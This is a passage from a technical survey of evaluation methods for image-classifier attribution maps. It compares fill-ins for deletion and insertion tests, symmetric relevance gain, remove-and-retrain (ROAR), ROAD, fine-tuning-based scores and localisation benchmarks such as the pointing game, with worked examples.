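The replacement for removed pixels affects the result even more than the choice between order and magnitude. *RISE* sets removed pixels to black in the deletion test but starts the insertion test from a blurred photograph. Blur avoids the sharp edges that restored pixels would have on a plain canvas, where the classifier could mistake an oval patch for a balloon. It also gave every method a higher insertion score. Blur was unsuitable for deletion because a classifier can often guess what a small blurred patch contains from its surroundings.

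These reasons are sensible, but a different fill-in can reverse the ranking even when the classifier is linear. Suppose an image has two pixels and the class score is 3x₁ + x₂. Pixel 1 is nearly black (0.1) and pixel 2 is white (1), so the score is 0.3 + 1.0 = 1.3. Gradient saliency ranks pixel 1 first, because the derivatives are 3 and 1. Gradient times Input ranks pixel 2 first, because the products are 0.3 and 1.0.

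| What the test does to each pixel | Scores if pixel 1 goes first | Scores if pixel 2 goes first | Method with the better order |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sets it to black | 1.3, 1.0, 0 | 1.3, 0.3, 0 | Gradient times Input |
| Darkens it by 0.1 | 1.3, 1.0, 0.9 | 1.3, 1.2, 0.9 | Gradient saliency |

When removed pixels are replaced with black, the AOPC is 0.77 for Gradient times Input and 0.53 for gradient saliency. When they are slightly darkened instead, the scores are 0.17 and 0.23, so the ranking reverses. Both tests use the same classifier, image and maps, and neither noise nor an unusual image explains the reversal.

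Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Baseline*, prove a general version for linear classifiers, whose score is a weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant. The first pixel removed stays missing for the rest of the test, the second for one step fewer, and so on. The area under the deletion curve is therefore smallest when the test removes pixels in order of how much each removal lowers the score, largest drop first.

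For a linear classifier, replacing pixel i with black lowers the output by wᵢxᵢ, the pixel's weight times its value. Gradient times Input, Occlusion and Integrated Gradients all rank pixels by this product when their own reference is black. RISE gives the same ranking because its values are half the product plus a constant. All four methods therefore get the best possible deletion score.

If the test instead changes every pixel by the same amount on average, the change in the model's score from removing a pixel depends only on that pixel's weight. Gradient saliency and SmoothGrad then give the best pixel order for both deletion and insertion, as long as they keep the sign of the derivative.

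The second proof needs a correction because Picard and colleagues add noise between 0 and 1, which brightens each pixel by 0.5 on average and raises the score wherever the weight is positive. Removing the pixels with the largest weights first then gives the worst deletion score. The result holds if the noise darkens the pixels, as in the table above. The correction doesn't affect the main conclusion, because the best order still depends only on the weights, not the products.

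Both tests of the two-pixel image are valid, but they measure different things. Blackening a pixel shows how much the score depends on that pixel being brighter than black, while darkening it slightly shows how sensitive the score is to a small change. Black fill-in also has the same problem with black objects as Gradient times Input. Blackening a black ball doesn't change the image, so a map that correctly marks the ball would gain nothing on the test.

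### Eleven fill-ins on a real network

Picard and colleagues then tested more than 15 attribution methods on a ResNet-50 with over 2,000 ImageNet photographs. They used several kinds of fill-in:

- noise with a uniform or normal distribution
- one colour, which could be black, random, or the mean or median of the dataset
- material from the photograph itself, such as its average colour or its own pixels shuffled
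- scrambled frequencies, which disturb either the strength or the position of the image's fine and coarse patterns.

The deletion ranking changed so much with the fill-in that someone could choose a fill-in to favour a particular method. The insertion ranking stayed fairly stable across 11 fill-ins and 14,000 maps. On a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, deletion was just as unstable and insertion was somewhat less stable than on the ResNet, across nine fill-ins and 6,000 maps.

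The stable insertion rankings aren't necessarily trustworthy, however. To judge whether each altered image was out of distribution, Picard and colleagues measured its distance from the nearest training image in the network's internal representation. On average, 80 per cent of the insertion score came from out-of-distribution images, whereas most of the deletion score came from images still close to the training data. They conclude that insertion mainly favours whichever method brings the image back close to the training data in the fewest steps. This would explain why the fill-in has so little effect on the insertion rankings, since every emptied image starts out of distribution.

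The two tests differ partly because their curves have different shapes. A good deletion curve falls early, so most of the area under it comes from photographs that are almost intact. But two methods get different deletion scores because their curves fall at different points, and an unfamiliar image can cause the fall. A large share of area from familiar images is therefore weak evidence that the difference between the methods is genuine.

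*Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) prefers deletion because it starts from the real photograph, while insertion starts from an arbitrary image. It also found that sharper maps did better on deletion and more diffuse maps on insertion. Its own attribution method dominated the deletion benchmark, and RISE did best on insertion. A user who picks one test is therefore also choosing, to some extent, between sharp and diffuse maps.

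### When the image is strange

The class score can fall because the test removed evidence that the classifier was using, or because it made an image that the classifier can't handle. Cohen, Chefer and Wolf (2025) show the second cause in *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods*. They blackened, blurred or averaged randomly chosen pixels in photographs, leaving most of the content visible. The classifiers still changed their predictions, and they labelled other altered photographs as a jigsaw puzzle or a fountain.

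Gomez and colleagues plotted the internal representations of altered bird photographs and found that masking 40 per cent of the image was enough to move them far from those of the unaltered photographs. Blurring also moved them, though apparently less far.

Strange images probably affect scattered maps more than compact ones, which would bias the comparison between methods. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) finds that isolated missing pixels lower the class score by more than the loss of information explains. A method that scatters its highest values across the photograph can therefore beat Grad-CAM, which marks compact regions, on the deletion test without having found better evidence.

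Cohen and colleagues' results fit this explanation. On convolutional networks, all three ordinary fill-ins (black, blur and mean colour) ranked SmoothGrad first. In a different kind of test, the image generator Stable Diffusion repainted the marked patches to look like the classifier's second choice of class, and a map succeeded if the classifier switched to that class. Grad-CAM or the related method FullGrad came first in this test. The researchers suspect that SmoothGrad's scattered pixels had helped it in the earlier tests.

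They also measured how far the attribution methods were from a random order of pixels, after rescaling each test's results to a common range. With mean-colour fill-in, the average distance was 0.22 on ResNet-50, 0.10 on VGG and only 0.07 on AlexNet, an older network. With repainting, it was 0.49, 0.55 and 0.69 on the same networks. On a vision transformer, mean colour separated the methods from a random order almost as well as repainting did, with distances of 0.54 and 0.57.

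A wider gap between real maps and random ones is desirable but doesn't prove that the repainting test ranks the real maps correctly. If the generator paints a convincing malamute onto a photograph of a husky, the classifier may switch to "malamute" whether or not the covered patch had mattered to its original prediction. Cohen and colleagues repaint at most half the image because beyond that the generator often just adds a second object. They also weight each success using the same attribution method's output on the repainted image, so part of the score measures the method's self-consistency.

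Removing single pixels in random order is also a harsh control for a compact map such as Grad-CAM's. A fairer control would remove randomly placed blocks the size of Grad-CAM's cells, because the holes left in the photograph would be similar to those Grad-CAM leaves.

### Removing evidence and keeping the image familiar

A good fill-in has to remove the evidence and leave an image that the classifier can handle. Picard and colleagues measured how much evidence a fill-in removed by how far the raw class scores fell as it replaced more of the image. They measured how strange the image became by the nearest-neighbour distance described above. Among the ordinary fill-ins, those that removed more evidence also produced stranger images. A ResNet given images made entirely of one fill-in often predicted a class with high confidence, so a patch that looks empty to a person may not be empty to the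 network.

Inpainting fills a gap with plausible content based on the rest of the image, which keeps the image familiar to the classifier. In *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024) removed random patches, filled them in five ways, and averaged the probability of the original class. The average stayed highest with inpainting by a diffusion model, the type of generator behind Stable Diffusion. The results closely matched those from a vision transformer that skipped the missing patches and so needed no fill-in. Blücher and colleagues regard this as an argument for diffusion inpainting.

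If the network still gives the class a high probability after removal, it may be using the patches that remain, which is what a test needs, or the fill-in may have restored the missing evidence. Blücher and colleagues count the high probability as a sign of reliability, whereas Picard and colleagues would count it as a failure to remove information. We can't tell from the probability alone which interpretation is right in a given case.

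Inpainting can make a faithful map do badly in a deletion test, as with the network that recognises huskies by the snow. When the test removes the snow, an inpainting model uses the rest of the scene to fill the gap with more snow. The network's score stays high, which counts against the map that correctly marked the snow. If another map marks the dog, the inpainting model may replace the dog with snow as well. Picard and colleagues also show two maps, one random and one structured, that lead to nearly the same reconstruction and would therefore get similar deletion scores.

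Their alternative is a fill-in made for each network. They search for an image that makes every input to the network's last layer zero, so that only fixed offsets, called biases, determine the class scores. In symbols, they look for the φ that minimises

‖g(F⁻¹(r·e^(iφ)))‖²

where g is the network up to its last layer and F⁻¹ turns a set of frequencies into an image. The search keeps the strength of each frequency, r, at the average for the dataset and changes only the positions of the patterns, φ. This makes the result more like a natural image. The images that came out for nine networks looked very different from one another, which supports the view that no single fill-in is neutral for every network.

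This fill-in removed more evidence than ordinary fill-ins that made the image equally strange. That is promising, but it doesn't show whether the fill-in leads to a more accurate ranking of attribution methods. The search also makes the image neutral as a whole, whereas a deletion test pastes pieces of it into a photograph, where their edges may form new patterns. Retraining the classifier on images with gaps would make the gaps familiar, but the test would then apply to a different classifier.

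### Subtracting one curve from the other

Blücher and colleagues propose a way to fix the test that doesn't require a perfect fill-in. They tested 40 set-ups on 100 ImageNet photographs, combining five fill-ins, four patch sizes and two differently trained ResNet-50s. The set-ups produced 17 different rankings of six attribution methods and a random order when the most relevant patches were removed first, and 23 when the least relevant were removed first. In one example, Integrated Gradients ranked first of three methods when patches from another training photograph filled the gaps, but last when the researchers either reversed the order of removal or switched to diffusion inpainting.

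Their explanation uses random removal as the baseline. Let R be the average class probability when patches are removed in random order, M the average when the most relevant go first, and L the average when the least relevant go first. A map's lead over chance is R − M on the first test and L − R on the second. If a harsh fill-in pushes R down to 0.1, no map can lead by more than 0.1 on the first test, so small chance differences can decide the ranking. On the second test, a map can lead by up to 0.9. A gentle fill-in keeps R high, which leaves more room for a lead on the first test and less on the second.

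Adding the two leads gives the symmetric relevance gain (SRG):

SRG = (R − M) + (L − R) = L − M

R cancels out, so a random map scores 0 on average whatever the fill-in. With SRG, the 40 set-ups produced only 7 rankings, which differed only in the order of neighbouring low-ranked methods. The scores also varied less across the set-ups. For LRP, the variance was 0.0005 with SRG, compared with 0.0110 for the first lead and 0.0128 for the second.

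Picard and colleagues tried SRG with 12 attribution methods and 10 fill-ins, and the ranking still depended on the fill-in. They describe SRG as no more stable than deletion or insertion, and suggest that Blücher and colleagues included too few fill-ins that remove a lot of information. Picard and colleagues also ranked more methods, which leaves more room for neighbours to swap places, so the two experiments aren't directly comparable.

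The two-pixel image shows why subtraction is only a partial repair. With black fill-in, SRG is 0.23 for Gradient times Input and −0.23 for gradient saliency. With slight darkening, the scores are −0.07 and 0.07, so the higher-scoring method still depends on the fill-in. SRG cancels any effect that a fill-in has on all pixel orders equally. But in this example, the pixel that matters more to the classifier also depends on the fill-in, and SRG can't cancel that. SRG is still worth reporting, because much of the disagreement on real networks evidently comes from effects shared by all orders.

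### Choosing a fill-in and reporting the test

The fill-in should suit the claim the map has to support. An auditor who suspects that a network relies on snow should avoid any fill-in that can reconstruct snow from the surroundings, which rules out inpainting as the main test. Inpainting is easier to defend for a question about which part of an object matters, where the background can't supply the missing evidence. Blücher and colleagues recommend combining SRG with a simple algorithm that extends the neighbouring pixels into the gap, because this algorithm needs far less computation than a diffusion model.

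A constant colour is a defensible replacement for removed pixels if the network treats it as uninformative. One check is whether the network gives nearly equal scores to all classes when shown an image of only that colour. The check has to use the actual network, because networks with the same architecture can respond differently. Blücher and colleagues compared two ResNet-50s as mean-coloured patches covered the image. One lost confidence quickly, while the other, trained with a more modern procedure, still confidently recognised heavily covered images.

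An attribution method has an advantage when it uses the same fill-in as the test. In a test by Blücher and colleagues that extended neighbouring pixels into the gaps, SHAP-style values scored an SRG of 0.47 when computed with the same fill-in and 0.40 when computed with the mean colour. LRP, the best method of another kind, scored 0.35, so SHAP-style values won with either fill-in. This is some reassurance for users of these benchmarks.

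No fill-in is perfect, so it is safest to choose several with different weaknesses before seeing any scores. If one method leads with all of them, the choice of fill-in probably doesn't explain its lead. If the leader changes with the fill-in, the user should either justify using one fill-in for the purpose or accept that the test hasn't shown which method is better. *From Flexibility to Manipulation* (2024) shows that innocent-looking changes to a metric's settings can greatly alter the outcome, and proposes ranking attribution methods across many settings as a defence. An average over settings can still mislead if most of them share the same flaw, so the individual results should be available too.

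A reader who wants to check a deletion or insertion result needs the following details:

- the fill-in, both in the test and in each attribution method that uses one
- whether the curve follows a probability or a raw score
- the size and shape of the batches, and how much of the image the test removes
- the full curves in both orders, with a random order and a dummy map of similar compactness for comparison
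- the number of photographs and the uncertainty in each score.

*What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) follows better practice on two of these points. It states its fill-in, the mean of each colour channel, and gives 95 per cent confidence intervals for its insertion scores. These intervals cover variation between photographs, but not how the scores would change with a different fill-in.

Authors should also state whether they trained an attribution method on the test itself. *Learn to Rank* (2026) openly trains on a smooth approximation of deletion and insertion. This is a reasonable way to find the pixels that move the score under one particular fill-in. But because the training aims for a high score on that test, evidence that the map is faithful has to come from a test with a different design.

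## Retraining, and other ways to keep altered images familiar

If a classifier fails on photographs with missing pixels because it has never seen any, one remedy is to train it on such photographs. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) introduced a test based on this idea, called ROAR ("remove and retrain"). Most later attempts to keep altered images familiar to the classifier were made in response to ROAR's faults.

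### Remove and retrain

ROAR alters a whole dataset instead of single photographs. For one attribution method and one removal level, such as 90 per cent, the procedure has five steps.

1. Train a classifier on the original images.
2. Make an attribution map for every training image and every test image.
3. In each image, replace the top 90 per cent of pixels with the average colour.
4. Train a new network on the altered training images, starting from random weights.
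5. Measure how often the new network picks the right class on the altered test images.

Low accuracy counts in the method's favour, because it suggests that the method found the pixels that predict the class.

Hooker and colleagues used ImageNet and two other collections, one of bird photographs and one of food photographs, and removed between 10 and 90 per cent of the pixels. They made 540 altered datasets, including some that kept the top-ranked pixels instead of removing them, and trained five ResNet-50 networks on each.

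They base their case for retraining on a test in which they removed pixels at random. The original network classified 76.7 per cent of intact ImageNet photographs correctly. With 90 per cent of the pixels gone, its accuracy fell to 0.5 per cent, but networks trained on such images reached 63.5 per cent. Most of the information needed to pick the class was therefore still there, but the original network couldn't use it.

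The attribution methods did much worse than their reputation suggested. These are the ImageNet results after removing the top 90 per cent of pixels (lower is better).

| Map | Accuracy after retraining (%) |
| --- | --- |
| VarGrad | 10.4 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 11.1 |
| Random order | 63.5 |
| Edges in the photograph | 65.9 |
| Gradient saliency | 66.8 |
| Integrated Gradients | 68.2 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 70.4 |

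Ordinary SmoothGrad also did worse than the random order. The two successful methods are variants of it. SmoothGrad-Squared squares each noisy map before averaging, and VarGrad takes the variance of the noisy maps. The table's results for both methods use plain gradients as the underlying maps.

A map with no information about the classifier should score the same as a random order, apart from noise. Three well-known methods scored 3 to 7 points worse than a random order. Results varied little between repeated training runs, so something systematic must have worsened the methods' scores, though not necessarily unfaithfulness.

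### A new network with new habits

ROAR measures the accuracy of a network retrained on the altered images, but the maps explain the original network. Suppose the original network recognises huskies only by the snow, and a faithful map marks the snow. After ROAR blanks the snow in every photograph, the new network can learn to recognise the dog's face instead. Accuracy barely falls, so the faithful map gets a bad score. A map that marks both the snow and the dog would score better, even though the original network never used the dog.

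Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that retraining changes the network and that redundant evidence is a problem. They argue that when accuracy does fall, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network. For redundant evidence, they suggest testing several removal levels and looking for a sudden drop when the last copy is removed. That wouldn't help the map that highlights the snow, because it gives the dog no importance and so gives no reason to remove it early.

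A fall in accuracy is also weaker evidence than it seems. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) ran ROAR on photographs of 200 bird species with two kinds of dummy map. Accuracy was 62.0 per cent when they removed 90 per cent of the image as scattered random pixels, but only 5.3 per cent when they removed the same area as one randomly placed rectangle. Neither map used the classifier, so the difference comes entirely from the shape of the removed area. Scattered pixels are therefore too easy a control for any method that marks compact regions. Hooker and colleagues noticed that VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared seemed to remove whole objects, but didn't compare these methods with random blocks.

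Song and colleagues then blurred real attribution maps slightly. Blurring uses neither the classifier nor the photograph, so by the data processing inequality it can't add information about the classifier. Yet it improved the average ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons. Among unblurred maps, smoothness accounted for 82 to 95 per cent of the variation in accuracy between methods.

Some of the improvement may be real, because averaging out noise can make the information in a map easier to use without adding any. The rectangle's result is harder to explain this way. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports a similar effect on CIFAR-10, a dataset of tiny images in ten classes. Grad-CAM did slightly better than the paper's own method, and the paper suggests this was because Grad-CAM's maps were smoother. Smoothing the method's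 maps closed the gap.

### When the blank shape gives away the class

Suppose a classifier has to decide whether an object is on the left (class 1) or right (class 2) of a photograph. A good map marks the object, so ROAR blanks the left half of every class 1 photograph and the right half of every class 2 photograph. This removes every object, but the new network can still learn that a blank left half means class 1 and a blank right half means class 2, and then classify every test image correctly. Anyone reading the score would conclude that the map had missed everything important, even though it had marked the correct pixels.

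Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, describe this leak with an identity from information theory:

I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′)

Here C is the class, M is the mask (the pattern of removed pixels) and x′ is the altered image. The mutual information I(x′; C) measures how much information the altered image contains about the class. The first term on the right is the information about the class in the remaining pixels once the mask is known. The second is the information in the mask alone, and the third is what the mask would add once the altered image is known.

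With two equally common classes, the class carries 1 bit of information. In the left-right example, the background adds nothing once the mask is known, so the first term is 0. The mask determines the class, so the second term is 1. The blank half is visible in the image, so seeing the mask separately adds nothing, and the third term is 0. The total is 1 bit, all of it from the mask. If the fill-in hid the hole perfectly, the third term would be 1 and would cancel the second, giving the correct total of 0.

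*Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) had already noted that the positions of missing pixels give a retrained network extra cues. Rong and colleagues measured how much these cues help by training a network on CIFAR-10 masks alone, without pixel values. For one attribution method, it reached almost 80 per cent accuracy, compared with 85 per cent for a network trained on the full images.

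### ROAD

Rong and colleagues developed a fill-in that is harder to detect. It sets each missing pixel to a weighted average of its eight neighbours, giving a weight of 1/6 to each of the four that share a side and 1/12 to each of the four diagonal ones. Where neighbouring pixels are also missing, their values depend on each other, so the computer solves for them together. The method then adds a little random noise to prevent a network from detecting the exact averages.

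One study compared eight attribution methods on CIFAR-10 using two tests, one removing the most relevant pixels first and the other removing the least relevant first. With retraining and the gaps filled with one colour, the two tests' rankings of the methods had a correlation of −0.01. With a new fill-in method, the correlation rose to 0.61. A smoothed version of Integrated Gradients, which had ranked last of four on one test and first on the other, now ranked first on both.

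The new fill-in also made retraining largely unnecessary. The rankings of attribution methods with and without retraining had a correlation of 0.84 when the most relevant pixels were removed first and 0.94 when the least relevant were, compared with 0.15 and 0.09 when the removed pixels were filled with one colour. Rong and colleagues therefore dropped retraining and called the resulting benchmark ROAD, for "remove and debias". It took 33 seconds to evaluate one method, compared with 3,903 seconds for ROAR on the same hardware.

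Without retraining, the network cannot learn what a blank left half means, so this kind of leak disappears. Unfamiliar images become a concern again, though a smaller one than before. Replacing missing pixels with an average of their neighbours hides scattered gaps well, but it probably turns a large hole into a smooth smear that no photograph contains.

The evidence for consistency is also narrow. All eight methods were versions of Integrated Gradients or Guided Backpropagation, and later work on more varied networks did not find that ROAD stabilised the rankings. ROAD does not remove the advantage of smooth maps either, since blurring improved the average result in 78 of Song and colleagues' 81 comparisons.

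### Fine-tuning once, with random gaps

The mask can't reveal the class if its position is random. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024) use this fact in the in-domain single-deletion score they present in *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*. They fine-tune an existing ImageNet network (train it a little further) after blanking one randomly chosen patch out of 16 in half of the training images. The other half stay intact so that whole photographs remain familiar too.

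The test then blanks each of the 16 patches in turn and, like Occlusion, records the drop in the class score, dₘ, for patch m. The map's prediction for that patch, Aₘ, is the sum of the map's values within it. The attribution method's score is the rank correlation between A₁, …, A₁₆ and d₁, …, d₁₆, averaged over all images. The test uses one fine-tuned network for all attribution methods, whereas ROAR trains new networks for each.

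The fine-tuned ResNet-50 classified 76.9 per cent of intact photographs correctly, against 76.1 per cent for the original. With the most damaging patch in each photograph blanked, the figures were 54.0 and 41.9 per cent. Hesse and colleagues also checked that the fine-tuned network still behaved like the original. The two networks' probabilities for the correct class differed by 0.049 on average, compared with 0.133 for a ResNet-50 and a VGG-16. This comparison is lenient because a network should resemble its own starting point more than it resembles a different design. The difference between two separately trained ResNet-50s would have been a stricter baseline.

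The choice of fill-in mattered much less than in deletion tests. When Hesse and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning and the test with random values or a heavy blur instead of a constant colour, the new rankings correlated with the original at 0.99 and 0.96.

The best general-purpose method scored 0.25 out of a possible 1. BagNet-33, a network that adds up evidence from small patches, scored 0.80. Its map comes directly from its own computation and so should do well, which is some evidence that the score is valid.

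The test blanks one patch at a time, so it doesn't count redundant evidence such as the dog's two ears. It also ignores detail within each patch. With 64 patches instead of 16, most methods scored between 0 and 0.06, too close to separate clearly.

Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024), in *F-Fidelity*, allow larger gaps by fine-tuning the network once on images with random pixels or patches missing. During the test, they remove a random selection of the pixels that the attribution map marks as important, and never more than were missing in the fine-tuning images.

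The F-Fidelity paper tested its method by adding increasing amounts of noise to Grad-CAM maps and comparing the resulting scores with the known order. A correlation of −1 means that the test ranked the maps correctly, from cleanest to noisiest. On a set of small ImageNet images, F-Fidelity reached −1.00 and ordinary removal without retraining reached −0.97. Retraining made the test worse here, as ROAR got 0.63, which means it tended to score noisier maps higher. Leakage could explain this, because noise breaks up the shapes that reveal the class. ROAR also tends to give smooth maps better scores, but that can't fully explain its errors, because noise makes a map less smooth.

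### Keeping the top pixels instead

Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, trace much of ROAR's results to how it handles negative values. Many attribution methods give a pixel a negative value if it counts against the class. ROAR removes the highest values first, so strongly negative pixels are removed last, although they may be highly informative.

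For example, a handwritten "7" contains a stroke that looks like a "1", and a map for "7" may give that stroke negative values. ROAR then leaves the stroke in the sevens but removes it from the ones, where it is the main evidence for the class. If the stroke appeared equally often in both digits before, it now appears only in sevens, and the new network can use it to identify them perfectly. Cai and colleagues prove a general version, in which evidence that two classes share becomes more informative after removal.

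This fits Hooker and colleagues' finding that squaring the maps, which discards the sign, took the three basic methods from below the random order to slightly above it. Signs can still be useful, since discarding them lowered the scores of the better methods on Hesse and colleagues' test.

Cai and colleagues make three changes:

- They keep the top pixels and remove the rest, so high accuracy becomes the good result.
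- They fine-tune the original network instead of training a new one.
- In the cheapest version, they retrain only the last layer, which turns the network's internal features into class scores. The earlier layers stay exactly as they were in the network being explained.

The extended version of *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* (2025) gives the percentage accuracies on CIFAR-10 with 90 per cent of the pixels removed.

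| Test | Random order | Gradient saliency | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Remove top pixels, retrain fully (ROAR; lower is better) | 63.3 | 74.1 | 84.2 | 79.5 |
| Keep top pixels, retrain fully (higher is better) | 63.3 | 72.6 | 83.5 | 83.9 |
| Keep top pixels, retrain last layer (higher is better) | 19.1 | 19.8 | 23.9 | 31.6 |

All three methods do worse than the random order on ROAR and better than it when the test keeps their top pixels. But the first two rows are suspiciously similar: for SmoothGrad, the bottom tenth of the pixels was as useful to a new network as the top tenth. Surviving negative pixels could cause this, and so could leakage, because the shape of the remaining pixels may reveal the class in both tests. Leakage raises accuracy, which hurts a map's score on ROAR but improves it when the test keeps the top pixels. The bottom row is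 the most convincing of the three because retraining only the last layer gives the network much less freedom to learn the class from the shape.

Hooker and colleagues also tried keeping the top-ranked pixels, but dismissed that test because it barely separated the methods. Cai and colleagues reply that ROAR seemed to separate them better only because the comparison mixed signed and unsigned maps.

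Cai and colleagues had theoretical reasons to expect Integrated Gradients to win, and they treat its win as support for the new tests. This reasoning is partly circular, and Integrated Gradients also had an advantage because its reference image matched the fill-in. A later result supports the tests because it went against the theory. On a transformer trained on ImageNet, keeping the tenth of the pixels that Integrated Gradients ranked highest gave an accuracy of 9.9 per cent, barely above the 8.0 per cent for a random order. Cai and colleagues found that the method had given high values to uninformative regions.

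The two fine-tuning approaches still give conflicting results on smoothing. On ResNet-50 with ImageNet, adding noise and averaging gave Integrated Gradients the best result on Cai and colleagues' tests but lowered its score on Hesse and colleagues' test. Both results could be correct, because Cai and colleagues remove up to 90 per cent of the pixels at once, while Hesse and colleagues remove one patch at a time.

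### What each test costs and measures

ROAR requires a lot of computation even before retraining begins. Integrated Gradients with 25 steps needs about 32 million gradient calculations to produce maps for ImageNet's 1.28 million training images.

| Test | Extra training | Reported cost | What the score describes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ROAR | New networks for every method and removal level | 3,903 seconds per method on CIFAR-10 | The data: how well a new network can predict the class without the marked pixels |
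| ROAD | None | 33 seconds per method on CIFAR-10 | The given network, on images with interpolated gaps |
| In-domain single-deletion score | One fine-tuning per network | About 7 hours for a ResNet-50 | A slightly altered network: which single patches raise its score |
| Keeping top pixels, last layer only | The last layer, for every method and removal level | About a hundredth of full retraining | Mostly the given network: whether its internal features still reveal the class |

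Sarpong and Commey still count ROAR among the more defensible tests of faithfulness because it explicitly controls for unfamiliar images. That argument is stronger when the question is about the data rather than a particular network. A researcher who wants to know where the signs of a disease appear in a scan may not care which signs one network uses, and could reasonably choose ROAR with random blocks as a control and a fill-in that hides the mask.

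An auditor who suspects that a network relies on snow needs to test that network itself. ROAD takes little enough compute to run first, but its fill-in, like inpainting, may restore the snow. The single-deletion score avoids this by using a constant colour, but if snow covers 12 of the 16 patches, blanking one leaves 11, and the class score may hardly change. The auditor could fine-tune the network on photographs with larger random blocks missing and then blank all the snow at once. But this training might teach the network to rely on the dog whenever the snow is missing, so the auditor would have to check that the fine-tuned network still makes the same mistakes as the original on intact photographs.

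## Tests where the right answer is known, wholly or in part

Removal tests estimate which pixels matter from how a network's output changes when images are altered, and much of their trouble comes from the altered images. Other tests score an attribution map by how well it agrees with an answer set in advance. The test's designers either mark the region the map should highlight, or build the images or the network so that only certain parts of the image can matter.

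### Boxes around objects

The easiest right answer to obtain is a box that a person has drawn around the object. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2016), in *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop*, used such boxes, as well as object outlines, for a test called the pointing game. The test takes a class present in the photograph, makes the map for that class and finds the map's highest pixel. The result is a hit if that pixel lies on an object of the class and a miss otherwise. Accuracy is hits/(hits + misses) for each class, averaged over the classes. Zhang and colleagues added a margin of 15 pixels around each object so that coarse maps would not lose points for their resolution.

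The pointing game uses only one pixel of the map. *Score-CAM* (2019) instead measures the share of the map's total value that falls inside the box. A map of random values scores, on average, the box's share of the image, so it scores 0.5 when the box fills half the frame. *Score-CAM* left out photographs in which the object took up more than half of the image. Klotz, Burgert and Demir (2025) point out in *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* that every map gets a perfect score on a satellite image that shows only farmland.

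Box overlap measures whether a map captures the object's extent as well as its position. The test keeps the map's pixels above some threshold, draws the tightest box around them and compares it with a box drawn by a person. The score is the intersection over union (IoU), the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. An IoU of 0.5 or more usually counts as a success. If the object's box is 200 × 200 pixels and the map's box is 100 × 100 and lies entirely inside it, the IoU is 10,000/40,000 = 0.25. The map fails even though every highlighted pixel is inside the object's box.

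This scoring comes from weakly supervised localisation, in which a network trained on class labels but not boxes is used to find objects. The aim is to cover the whole object, whereas a classifier may need only a dog's face. Zhang and colleagues' results show how much the two aims differ. They compared a plain version of their method with a contrastive one, which subtracts the map for "not an elephant" from the map for "elephant". On the network GoogleNet, the contrastive version scored 85.1 per cent in the pointing game on one collection, against 79.3 per cent for the plain version. On ImageNet boxes, the contrastive version failed for 57.0 per cent of photographs, against 38.7 per cent for the plain version, because it usually marked only the most distinctive part of the object.

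The threshold can also make methods appear to improve when they have not. Published scores on a collection of bird photographs rose from 49.4 per cent for class activation mapping (CAM), the forerunner of Grad-CAM, to 62.3 per cent. In *Evaluation for Weakly Supervised Object Localization*, Choe, Oh and colleagues (2020) reran CAM and later methods proposed as improvements on it, using the same amount of tuning data for each and a measure that did not depend on a fixed threshold. None of the later methods beat CAM's average over three collections.

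### When the classifier looks at something else

All these scores rest on the assumption that the classifier relies on the object itself. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, the map for "sink" pointed at the tap. They count this as a failure and explain it by the fact that taps and sinks usually appear together in photographs. But if the network had learned to recognise sinks by their taps, the map was correct. *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps* (2020) states the assumption and reports a deletion test alongside the pointing game.

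The problem also arises in ordinary cases. *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (2026) discusses a widely used set of brain scans in which the type of tumour can be predicted from parts of the scan outside the tumour. A network trained on these scans may use evidence from both inside and outside the tumour. If a new training technique moves more of the heatmap onto the tumour, the localisation score rises, but the higher score is not evidence that the tumour pixels affect the output most.

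Choe and colleagues prove that even a perfect map of the evidence can fail. Take p(duck | patch), the probability that a photograph shows a duck given one small patch of it, as the patch's value in the map. Suppose the duck photographs in a collection contain 20 patches of duck feet and 600 of water, and the other photographs contain 5 patches of similar feet and 100 of water. Then

p(duck | feet) = 20/25 = 0.80 and p(duck | water) = 600/700 = 0.86.

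Any threshold that keeps the feet also keeps the water, so no threshold outlines the duck. Choe and colleagues suggest changing the data. Adding photographs of empty lakes, with 1,700 more patches of water, would lower p(duck | water) to 600/2,400 = 0.25, and the feet would stand out. The map would be no more accurate as an account of the evidence, but its localisation score would improve.

The opposite error is just as easy to make, because photographers usually put their subjects in the middle, so a map can locate the object without using any information from the classifier. In Zhang and colleagues' pointing game, always pointing at the centre of the image scored 69.5 per cent on one collection, ahead of LRP's 68.1 on one of the networks. *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers* (2017) reports that a box in the middle of the frame beat two earlier methods on ImageNet localisation.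 Choe and colleagues' control, a round blob at the centre, scored 48.9 on ImageNet, compared with 62.4 for CAM.

Their other comparison is stronger evidence against using localisation to test explanations. They trained a separate network to outline objects, using between 5 and 25 annotated images per class. It scored 65.6 on ImageNet and 85.0 on the birds, where CAM scored 62.4 and 70.8. A user who chose by score would therefore pick a network that doesn't explain any classifier. *Classifier-agnostic saliency map extraction* (2018) deliberately trains a model to produce saliency maps that are independent of any particular classifier, and evaluates it by ImageNet localisation. That is a sensible way to find objects, but a good result can't be evidence of faithfulness, because the maps aren't meant to explain any one classifier.

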